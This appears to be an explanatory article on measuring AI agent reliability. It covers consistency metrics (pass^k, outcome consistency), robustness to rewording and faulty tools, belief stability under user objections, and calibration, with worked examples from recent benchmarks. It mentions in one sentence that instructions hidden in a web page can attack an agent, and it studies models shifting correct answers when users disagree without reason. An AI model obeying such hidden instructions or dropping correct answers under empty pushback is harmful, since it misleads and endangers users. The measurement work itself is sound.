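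For a given average success probability, pass^k is highest when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and lowest when every task has the same success probability. For two runs, pass^2 is $\mu^2+\tau^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the tasks' success probabilities and $\tau^2$ is their variance. This gives 0.64 + 0.16 = 80% for Agent A and 0.64 + 0 = 64% for Agent B.

Consistency is valuable for recurring tasks. If Agent A prepares a monthly sales report correctly once, it will also get next month's right, whereas Agent B would still have a 20% chance of getting the next one wrong. Consistency also affects fairness. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. A consistent agent would give two customers with the same claim the same answer, though that answer might be wrong.

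If a user can recognise a correct result and allows up to four attempts, Agent B will produce one on 99.8% of tasks, whereas retrying never helps Agent A. Agent B's advantage holds when failed attempts can be discarded, as with a program that has to pass automated tests, but not when a failed attempt does lasting harm, such as sending a refund to the wrong person.

The difference between the agents does not matter when each task comes up only once, cannot be retried, and nobody can tell beforehand which tasks will fail. If a service answers 1,000 unrelated questions from 1,000 visitors, the expected number of failures is 200 with either agent. If Agent A's failures follow a pattern that people can recognise in new tasks, users can avoid giving it some of the tasks it would fail, but a high pass^k does not show that such a pattern exists.

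Runs can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement between runs is a different measure from pass^k, which counts only cases in which every run is correct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning over patient records, splits agreement into pass^k and the share of cases in which every run gives the same wrong verdict. A hospital that looked only at agreement could trust a diagnosis that was wrong in every run.

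Used together, pass@k and pass^k can show what kind of improvement a developer has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, a form of training that makes successful behaviour more likely. They used 507 business tasks in five areas, such as banking support and retail. Averaged over the five areas, success in a single attempt rose from about 52% to 61%. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The estimates of pass^k, however, rose. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve some of the time. Despite the higher average, the observed success rate in banking support fell on 28 tasks, while it rose on 69.

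### Outcomes, actions and costs

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that does not depend on whether the agent succeeds or fails. They run each of $T$ tasks $K$ times, take the share of successes $\hat p_t$ for each task, and calculate

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

They call this outcome consistency. A task contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With exact success probabilities, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.36. The airline agent that approves three refunds out of five scores 0.04.

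An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the number means little without a success rate beside it.

Small numbers of runs push the score up. An agent whose result on each task is a fair coin toss should score 0. But five tosses cannot split evenly. They come out three to two with probability 20/32 (a score of 0.04), four to one with probability 10/32 (0.36) and all the same with probability 2/32 (1). The expected score is therefore 0.2, even with thousands of tasks. In general, the expected score for a task is

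$$\mathbb E\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\right]=(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

Agent B would average 0.49 over five runs, while Agent A would still score 1, so the bias makes the two agents look more alike. Testers can remove the bias by replacing each task's score $s$ with $(Ks-1)/(K-1)$. This changes the coin-tossing agent's expected score from 0.2 to 0.

Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that describes an earlier version of these measures, gives a formula with a more serious fault. It divides the variance of a task's results by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ and subtracts the ratio from 1. Because of how the page defines the variance, the ratio for five runs is practically 1.25 whenever their results differ. The page sets negative scores to zero, so a task with four successes out of five scores zero, the same as a task with three. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome-consistency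 calculation in an early draft, and the published paper uses the squared formula.

Two runs can reach the same result through different actions. Rabanser and colleagues compare these actions in two ways. For distributional consistency, they count how often each type of action occurs in each run and measure the distance between the two sets of frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. For sequential consistency, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, and divide by the length of the longer list. Each score is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of runs.

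Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in another. Each action occurs once in each run, so the distributional score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions, so the sequential score is 0.5. The difference in order would matter to an auditor who must confirm that the agent always reads a file before editing it.

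Costs vary too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. For each resource, such as money, time or tool calls, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and apply an exponential:

$$C_{\text{res}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

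Here $R$ is the set of resources. The score is 0.82 if the standard deviation of every resource is a fifth of its mean, and 0.37 if the two are equal. The score depends on which runs are included, because an agent that gives up early uses fewer resources. In the paper, the resource score covers successful runs only, whereas the earlier *Methodology* page includes all runs.

The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, routes and resources, which does not suit every task. Someone who asks twice for ten birthday party ideas probably wants ten different ones the second time. An agent that can reach its goal by several routes may also work better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest that users leave out or reweight the measures that conflict with their purpose.

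### Where the variation comes from

Randomness in the choice of tokens is only one source of inconsistency. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks, to study agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and in all ten runs on about 36% (pass^10), so on roughly 42% of tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

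To remove the randomness in the model, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used routines whose arithmetic does not depend on server load. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the open model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. If every run had been identical, pass^3 would have equalled the single-run success rate, but OpenCUA's single-run rate was 25.9%, so its runs still varied. This variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window may open later in one run than in another.

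Unclear instructions also cause inconsistency between runs. If a request has two reasonable interpretations and the grader accepts only one, an agent that varies its interpretation will sometimes fail. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would check, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5.

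Much of this improvement came from a higher success rate rather than steadier behaviour. The gap between single-run success and pass^3 shrank by about two percentage points for GPT-5 and three for Claude, and grew by about two for Kimi. The rewritten instructions also gave the agents information from the answer key, which a real user would not have.

Runs that share hidden conditions can make a system look more consistent than it is. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a prompt template and stored intermediate results among the conditions that repeated runs may share. Suppose an agent's success probability on a task is 100% on days when a website works well and 60% on days when it is slow, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Its average success probability is 80%. The chance that four runs all succeed is 41% if they are made on four randomly chosen days, but 56% if they are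 all made on the same day. A tester who makes every run on one afternoon may therefore overestimate the chance that four runs in different weeks will all succeed.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues applied these measures to 544 easy questions, running each one six times. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original "seed" question and three variants that require the same skill but differ in their details. One family is about coloured lettering, such as the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve counting objects, sorting lists or following an arrow.

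The main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that all 16 runs succeed when each of the four prompts in a family is run four times. The researchers estimate pass^4 for each prompt from its six runs, multiply the four estimates in a family, and average over the families. The five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The table shows seven of the 18 models at their highest tested reasoning effort.

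| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

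Most of the drop in the last column is expected because a model must pass all four prompts in a family instead of one. If its results on the four prompts were unrelated, its family score would be its pass^4 raised to the fourth power, which averages 83% for the five best models. The actual average is only slightly higher, at 85.8%, so failing one prompt is weak evidence that a model will fail the other three. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt.

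**Steady and intermittent failures.** A failure is steady if the model missed the prompt in all six runs and intermittent if it missed it in only some. Each kind caused about half of the average shortfall in family pass^4, but the split differs greatly between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 percentage points apart, so nearly all its failures are steady. It misses the equivalent of about 11 prompts almost every time, enough to explain its shortfall in the equivalent of about ten families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's pass@4 and pass^4 are 31 points apart, so many of its failures are intermittent.

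This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Kelly and colleagues report that, for the 12 best models, at least one of the 16 runs succeeded in 99.3% to 100% of families. They infer that when leading models fail elementary tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of the underlying capability. But one success on any of the four prompts is enough to count, so a model that always solves three prompts and never solves the fourth gets full credit on this measure and zero on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra's results look much like this. It can usually answer a similar question, but repeating the difficult prompt would rarely help it.

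Many models often fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three prompts produced 11 failures in total. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers overall, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

**Reasoning effort.** Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it increased family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but made almost no difference for Gemini 4 Neon. The improvement was mostly on tasks involving text and symbols. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision families.

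Extra reasoning eliminated nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's intermittent failures but did not reduce the share of tasks it failed in every run. The share it solved in all four runs (pass^4) rose from 90.7% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while the share it solved at least once (pass@4) stayed at 97.9%.

The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs and the failure looked absurd. They filtered the variants in a similar way, using seven models. This filtering made the exam a test for finding faults. It may also have affected the comparison between companies, because a model that failed more often during selection accounts for more of the prompts, and its successors may share its weaknesses.

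People did not score close to 100%. Four people tried each seed prompt once, without calculators or other tools. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, they were right in 90.8% of attempts, which is lower than the pass@1 of each of the 12 best models on the whole exam. That figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four people solved. On all 315 candidate seeds, people scored 80.3%. A reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

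No person answered a whole family four times, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%. The exam therefore does not show that models are less reliable than people on these questions, but it does show that the two groups do worst on different kinds of questions. People did best on the vision seeds (84%) and worst on the mathematical ones (76%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Because the two groups answered different sets of seeds, only the order of the categories is comparable. That order suggests that a person can catch many of a model's mistakes about a picture at a glance.

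Kelly and colleagues have good evidence that the questions were not simply hard or unclear. The models did no better on the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved. Sixteen of the 18 models were also released after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of them were not just being tested on their own past failures. A second model audited the grader and found few correct answers marked wrong.

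### What more runs can and cannot improve

GPT-6.2 Astra has a family score of 92.4% ± 4.3 percentage points, and GPT-6.2 Sol has one of 86.9% ± 5.2 points (95% margins of error). Whether more runs would narrow such margins depends on the source of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu separate the variation between runs of the same task from the differences between tasks. They derive this separation for an average success rate, which is a simpler measure than a family score.

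Suppose a tester draws $M$ tasks independently from a large population and runs each one $N$ times. Task $i$ has a true success probability $p_i$. If the tester knew which task it was, the only uncertainty in its observed success rate $\hat p_i$ would come from the runs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i\mid p_i)=\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}$$

The tester could also have drawn an easier or harder task. The law of total variance, a standard rule of probability, says to average the variance within tasks and add the variance between them, $\tau^2$:

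$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i)=\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb E[p(1-p)]}{N}$$

The benchmark score $\bar p$ is the mean of $M$ independent values like this, so its variance is $M$ times smaller:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb E[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, then $\tau^2$ is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the score, is the square root of the variance.

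| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

With 20 tasks, the estimated average success rate would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points even if each task were run a million times. A tester who can do 400 runs and wants only the average will get a much more precise estimate by running 400 tasks once each than by running 20 tasks 20 times each. Measuring consistency still requires repeating at least some tasks.

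The value of repeated runs also differs between the two agents. On 100 tasks run once each, the standard error is 4 points for both. With ten runs per task, it falls to 1.3 points for Agent B, whose uncertainty comes entirely from variation between runs, but stays at 4 points for Agent A, which gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5 points, about a third of that.

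If the tester cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as a company's 50 standard forms, differences between those tasks add no uncertainty to the average, so the $\tau^2$ term drops out. Enough runs can then make the average as precise as the tester wants. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten repeated test runs on the same 500 programming tasks. The spread of their results measures variation between runs on those tasks, and does not include uncertainty about how an agent would do on other programming tasks.

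The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. Related tasks add less information than the same number of independent ones, which is why Kelly and colleagues calculated most of their margins of error by resampling whole families of related prompts rather than single prompts. Extra runs also cannot correct for a selection of tasks, such as the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, that does not match ordinary requests.

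## Robustness to changes that should not matter

A system is robust if it keeps performing well when its input or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. A robustness test changes the wording of the request, the format of some data or the behaviour of a tool while keeping the task and its acceptable answers the same, whereas a consistency test repeats a task under the same conditions. In practice, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) allows any change to a question that leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to answer.

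Consistent output is not enough to make a system reliable. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the example of an image classifier that answers "dogs" for every picture. It is useless, but it is perfectly robust in one common sense because no change to the picture can alter its answer. To assess reliability, they compare the output with the correct answer rather than with the system's earlier output.

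Deliberate attacks, such as hiding instructions to an agent in a web page, remain a matter for security analysis, while a customer's typing "refnud" is part of ordinary use. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) separates the question of whether any small change can cause a failure, which matters most for security, from the question of how likely a failure is when changes occur at random, which matters most for reliability.

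### Many wordings of one task

An operational profile says how often each task comes up, but it usually describes tasks broadly. "Dispute a late fee" may be a single entry, although customers phrase it in thousands of ways. Zhao adds a second distribution, $K(x\mid d)$, the probability that a user with task $d$ expresses it as the exact input $x$. Local probabilistic robustness is the chance of success over that distribution:

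$$r(d)=\sum_x K(x\mid d)\,p(x)$$

Suppose 70% of customers with a late-fee dispute describe it in a plain sentence, and the billing bot succeeds on 98% of these messages. Another 20% paste in a badly formatted bill (90% success), and the remaining 10% write in text-message shorthand (60% success). The bot's local robustness on this task is 0.7 × 98% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.6%. A tester who tried only plain sentences would have reported 98%.

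If $\pi(d)$ is the probability that the next task is $d$, the failure probability for the whole service is

$$q=\sum_d \pi(d)\sum_x K(x\mid d)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)=\sum_d \pi(d)\,\bigl(1-r(d)\bigr)$$

This is the earlier formula for $q$ with the probability of each input split into two parts, the task and its wording. An assessor who forgets this can count the same failures twice. If the company grades a random sample of real late-fee conversations, the sample already contains shorthand and messy bills in their usual proportions, so the success rate should be near 92.6%. Multiplying that rate by a robustness score of 92.6/98, or 0.945, would give 87.5%, which is too low.

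$K$ is hard to estimate. Zhao suggests studying how users reword their own requests, or asking people to express a given need in their own words. If the frequencies are still uncertain, an assessor can use the worst case within a plausible range. For example, if up to 30% of customers might use shorthand, with correspondingly fewer using plain sentences, the bot's robustness could be as low as 85%.

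The 2021 paper's method for grouping inputs does not carry over to language. Zhao and colleagues divided a square of data points into 62,500 small cells and weighted each cell's failure rate by how often inputs fell there. They made the cells narrower than the smallest gap between points with different correct labels, so that each cell would normally have only one right answer. Sentences have no such safe distance because changing one word can reverse an instruction, as when "at most 600 words" becomes "at least 600 words."

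### Ratios of success rates

Rabanser and colleagues use a simpler measure that needs no frequencies. They run the same tasks with and without a change and divide one success rate by the other, with a maximum of 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

Prompt robustness is tested by rewording the instructions. Environment robustness is tested by changing the format of what the agent works with, for example by reordering data fields, changing how dates appear or renaming a tool's parameters. Fault robustness is tested by making tools time out or return errors. An agent that normally solves 80 of 100 tasks, but only 72 when the date format changes, has an environment robustness of 72/80, or 0.9.

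Capping the score at 1 makes it slightly too low on average when a change has no effect. For example, if chance alone moves the second result from 80 to either 76 or 84, the scores are 0.95 and 1, which average 0.975.

A larger problem is that gains and losses cancel out. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 80 with the original wording and tasks 21 to 100 with a paraphrase. Its ratio is 80/80, or 1, although 40 of the 100 results have changed. The ratio is accurate as a measure of average performance, since the agent fails 20% of the tasks with either wording. But if a company tested only the original wording and gave its staff a list of the 80 tasks the agent solved, the agent would fail 20 of them when staff used the paraphrase.

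Some results that change when a task is reworded may have changed by chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, two runs with identical wording will differ on 32 tasks out of 100 on average (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Testers have to run each wording several times to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

This cancellation also occurs in practice. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the urgency of medical cases on 527 clear cases, each presented in an exam format and a conversational format. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% in both. But the reported significance test (p = 0.919) implies that the model judged about 96 cases (18%) correctly in one format but not the other, with 48 in each direction. Some of these differences could be due to variation between runs.

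Romanou and colleagues use a measure that detects such changes. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers a given variant of a question correctly and 0 otherwise. Its variance comes partly from differences between questions, $D$, and partly from differences between variants, $P$, of the same question. The "brittleness" score is the second part's share of the total:

$$\text{brittleness}=\frac{\mathbb E_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

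In the 100-task example, the total variance is 0.16 and the 40 changed tasks contribute 0.10, so brittleness is 62.5%. Brittleness was about 50% for most of the open models the researchers tested, and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each variant only once, so these figures include variation between runs and are upper limits on brittleness.

The share can be high even when few answers change. An agent that solves 99 of 100 tasks with both wordings, and the last task with only one, has a brittleness of about 50%, because its results vary in almost no other way.

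### Success on every variant

A stricter measure counts a task as a success only if the system succeeds on every variant. In the 100-task example, that score is 60%. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, call this measure reliable@k, where $k$ is the number of related prompts. It differs from pass^k, which repeats a single prompt.

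IFEval is a set of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. One study expanded each request into a set of ten related prompts. GPT-5, the best of the 46 models tested, met the requirements of 95.9% of the original requests but passed all ten prompts in only about 78% of the sets.

Part of this drop is expected because a model must pass ten prompts instead of one. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each one, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time.

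Many of the variants also change the task. Dong and colleagues turn a request for "at least 400 words" into one for "around 450 words", and add further requirements to other prompts. They call the results "cousin prompts". A user would reasonably expect a model that can handle one of these prompts to handle the others. But the acceptable answers differ, so only the rephrased prompts test robustness in the strict sense. The prompt families in *Humanity's First Exam* also contain related tasks rather than rewordings of one task.

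Requiring success on every variant gives rare wordings the same weight as common ones, and adding variants can lower the score but never raise it. This requirement is therefore suitable for promising that a service will handle a fixed list of wordings, but estimating the failure rate in use requires weighting each variant by its frequency in $K$.

### Sensitivity to wording and format since 2023

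The best-known result on prompt formats comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers changed only details that an ordinary user might choose without thinking, such as the capitalization of a label, the punctuation after it, or spacing. "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". Each prompt contained one or more worked examples in the same format. The researchers measured the spread, which is a model's accuracy with its best format minus its accuracy with its worst.

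In an extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 percentage points on one task. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median spread was 7.5 points with ten formats per task. In a wider search of 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The format could also change whether LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B scored higher. When one model led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

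Part of the sensitivity reported in such studies came from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. However, rigid scoring does not fully explain the results of Sclar and colleagues (2023). They found even larger spreads when they graded the text the models wrote, though they still required it to begin with the expected answer.

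Stable averages again hid changes in individual answers. When people graded 50 of Gemma-2's science answers under all 12 templates, at least one template changed the result for 14% of the questions. Across all six benchmarks, Hua and colleagues found that 73% of questions had the same result under every template, which they present as evidence of stability. The results for the other 27% depended on the choice of template.

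*Brittlebench* (version dated October 2026) covers more recent models. The table gives the loss in accuracy from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos and split words. Padding means stray spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
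|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points, but it lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20. Word-level changes, however, lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as the open models' scores. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss across three such changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A single type of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

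GPT-5 did much better in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. It scored 98.8% with no special instructions and 98.6% with either an expert persona or a prescribed answer format. Claude Opus 4's scores also varied by no more than 0.2 points. These prompts did not alter the questions, whereas Romanou and colleagues damaged the question text and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

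Larger changes of format can still have large effects. In *AcuityBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% in the exam format and 72.7% in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in conversation, scoring 78.0% compared with 70.8% in the exam format. An exam score could therefore overstate or understate how well a model performs in conversation.

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for how far the effect has shrunk since 2023. The 76 points, for instance, are the worst result on one task, while the figures in the table are averages over whole benchmarks. For the strongest models tested, stray formatting now changes the average by a few points at most, but typing errors and a switch from exam to conversation can still lower it by 5 to 13 points. The newest models in these studies are older than GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

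### Faulty tools

An agent also depends on tools that sometimes fail. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varied the wording of requests and injected tool faults in four areas, including travel booking and customer support. It measured success by the final state of the system, such as whether the right booking existed, because two successful runs can use different words and steps. Tool faults reduced performance more than rewording did.

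*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults that produce an error message, such as a timeout or a missing tool, from faults in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong value. An agent can respond to an error message by trying again or using another tool, but if a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, no message alerts the agent to the error. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which contains 15,456 altered tasks, agents with high success rates under normal conditions did much worse when the tools' output was altered.

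A planned fault may never occur. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of trials, because in the rest the agent never called the affected tool. The paper excludes those other trials from its analysis. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time normally and 40% of the time when it meets a missing tool. The true ratio of the two rates is 0.5, but if 29% of the trials counted contained no fault, the measured ratio would be 0.65.

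Fault robustness is also a poor guide to reliability unless we know how often tools fail. The same agent would succeed on 79.6% of tasks overall if faults affected 1% of them, but on 64% if faults affected 40%. *SilentProbe* (2026) criticises earlier tests for injecting faults at rates that nobody had measured in real services. *Bench2Robust* (2026) makes 40% of tool calls faulty, so a task with five calls avoids faults 8% of the time. The paper describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates.

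Some faults change what the agent can achieve. If the only source of a price returns the wrong price, no agent can give the right one, and the best it can do may be to give a warning or refuse. *Bench2Robust* adds other ways to complete its retail tasks, such as finding a product by name when the lookup by product number fails. If a task has no such alternative, the tester has to decide whether a clear report of the problem counts as success.

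### Beliefs under challenge

In a conversation, the input keeps changing after the model has answered. A user may disagree without giving a reason, and the model should not change a correct answer in response. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined whether a model's internal state shows which answers will stay the same.

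They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to label statements as true, false or neither. The researchers count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe labels it true. To measure how stable a belief $P$ is, they pair it with every other statement $x$ that the probe does not label false, and present the model with "Given $x$, $P$". Graded belief stability is the share of these pairings in which support for $P$ stays above a threshold $t$:

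$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\left|\{x\in X: \Pr(P\mid x)>t\}\right|}{|X|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of those other statements, and $t$ is the lowest support among the model's beliefs. If $X$ contains 200 statements and support for "Oslo is in Norway" stays above $t$ alongside 170 of them, its stability is 0.85. "Paris is in France" may have equally strong support when the model is asked about it alone, but be more stable because the model gives little support to any other location for Paris.

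Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 open models on three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same support but different stability. Each model first judged a statement true or false, then faced three objections from a simulated user. The researchers recorded how much the probability of the model's first answer changed after each objection.

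The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was small, between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points per objection for a typical model, depending on the subject. Its 95% confidence interval lay wholly above zero in 11 combinations, wholly below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The combinations also share models and statements, so the 36 results are not independent.

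The measure of movement counts both increases and decreases in support, so the study does not show how often the models abandoned correct answers. All 12 models date from between February 2024 and March 2025. The values of $\gamma$ also depend on how they are estimated, so a score of 0.85 can mean different things in different set-ups.

### When a change does matter

All these measures assume that the tester has correctly judged what should stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as equivalent requests, but at a phone company where one subscription covers several plans, an agent would be right to treat them differently. Romanou and colleagues checked samples of their changes with a language model and, for the riskiest types, three experts. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. But GPT-4o wrote their paraphrases, and they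 acknowledge that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. The small losses from paraphrasing may therefore understate the effect of people's more varied wording.

**Translation.** Rabanser and colleagues count translations as rewordings. This works for a refund request, but a request for a rhyming couplet or the number of letters in a word becomes a different task in another language. When the task stays the same, an assessor can record the mix of languages in either the operational profile or $K$, but recording it in both would count the same failures twice.

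Suppose a bot correctly tells a customer that a purchase qualifies for a refund, and the customer then mentions that the purchase was 14 months ago, outside the refund period. The bot should change its answer. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that withstood all counterevidence would be highly stable but not reliable, and they advise against treating stability as a score to maximise. A fair test would mix empty objections with real corrections and report the results separately, because a model that never changed its answer would handle every empty objection correctly while failing to accept any real correction.

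Romanou and colleagues found that some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by up to about 45%. Few people would type a question with both changes, so these variants get almost no weight in $K$, although they can still help developers find faults. But software also writes prompts. If a company's template puts quotation marks around every customer's message, that format appears in every request even though no person would choose it, and the company should test it first.

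## Whether failures can be foreseen

Predictability is how well people can foresee failures, either from a system's stated confidence or from the nature of the task. Foreseeable failures are easier to manage than the same number of unexpected ones. For example, if a translation tool fails only on legal contracts, a firm can send its contracts to a human translator and use the tool for everything else.

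Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues make the stronger claim that predictable failures are preferable even to rarer unpredictable ones. Whether this is true depends on costs. Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 tasks, an undetected failure costs $100, and a $10 check always finds and repairs a failure. If the agent marks exactly the tasks it will fail, the user checks those 30 and spends $300. Without the marks, the user either spends $1,000 checking everything or checks nothing and loses $3,000 to failures. The marks can never leave the user worse off than the same number of unmarked failures would, because the user can ignore the marks.

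Suppose another agent fails only five tasks but marks none of them. Leaving its work unchecked costs $500, so the agent with 30 marked failures is still cheaper. If an undetected failure costs only $20, the second agent costs $100 and is the better choice.

The example assumes that somebody receives the warning in time. If an agent reports low confidence only after sending a payment, the warning is too late, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to read its warnings. The recipient must also be able and willing to act on the warning. A company with no Finnish speakers cannot check a doubtful Finnish translation, and some users ignore warnings altogether. Staff also need enough time, and if they can check only ten of the 30 marked failures, they will miss the other 20. Zhao argues that the reliability required of a language model depends on the safeguards, recovery procedures and human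 review around it. The value of the model's warnings depends on them too.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. If an agent is well calibrated, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort $N$ tasks into bins by confidence, compare each bin's mean confidence $\bar c_b$ with its success rate $\bar y_b$, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks $n_b$:

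$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\bigr|$$

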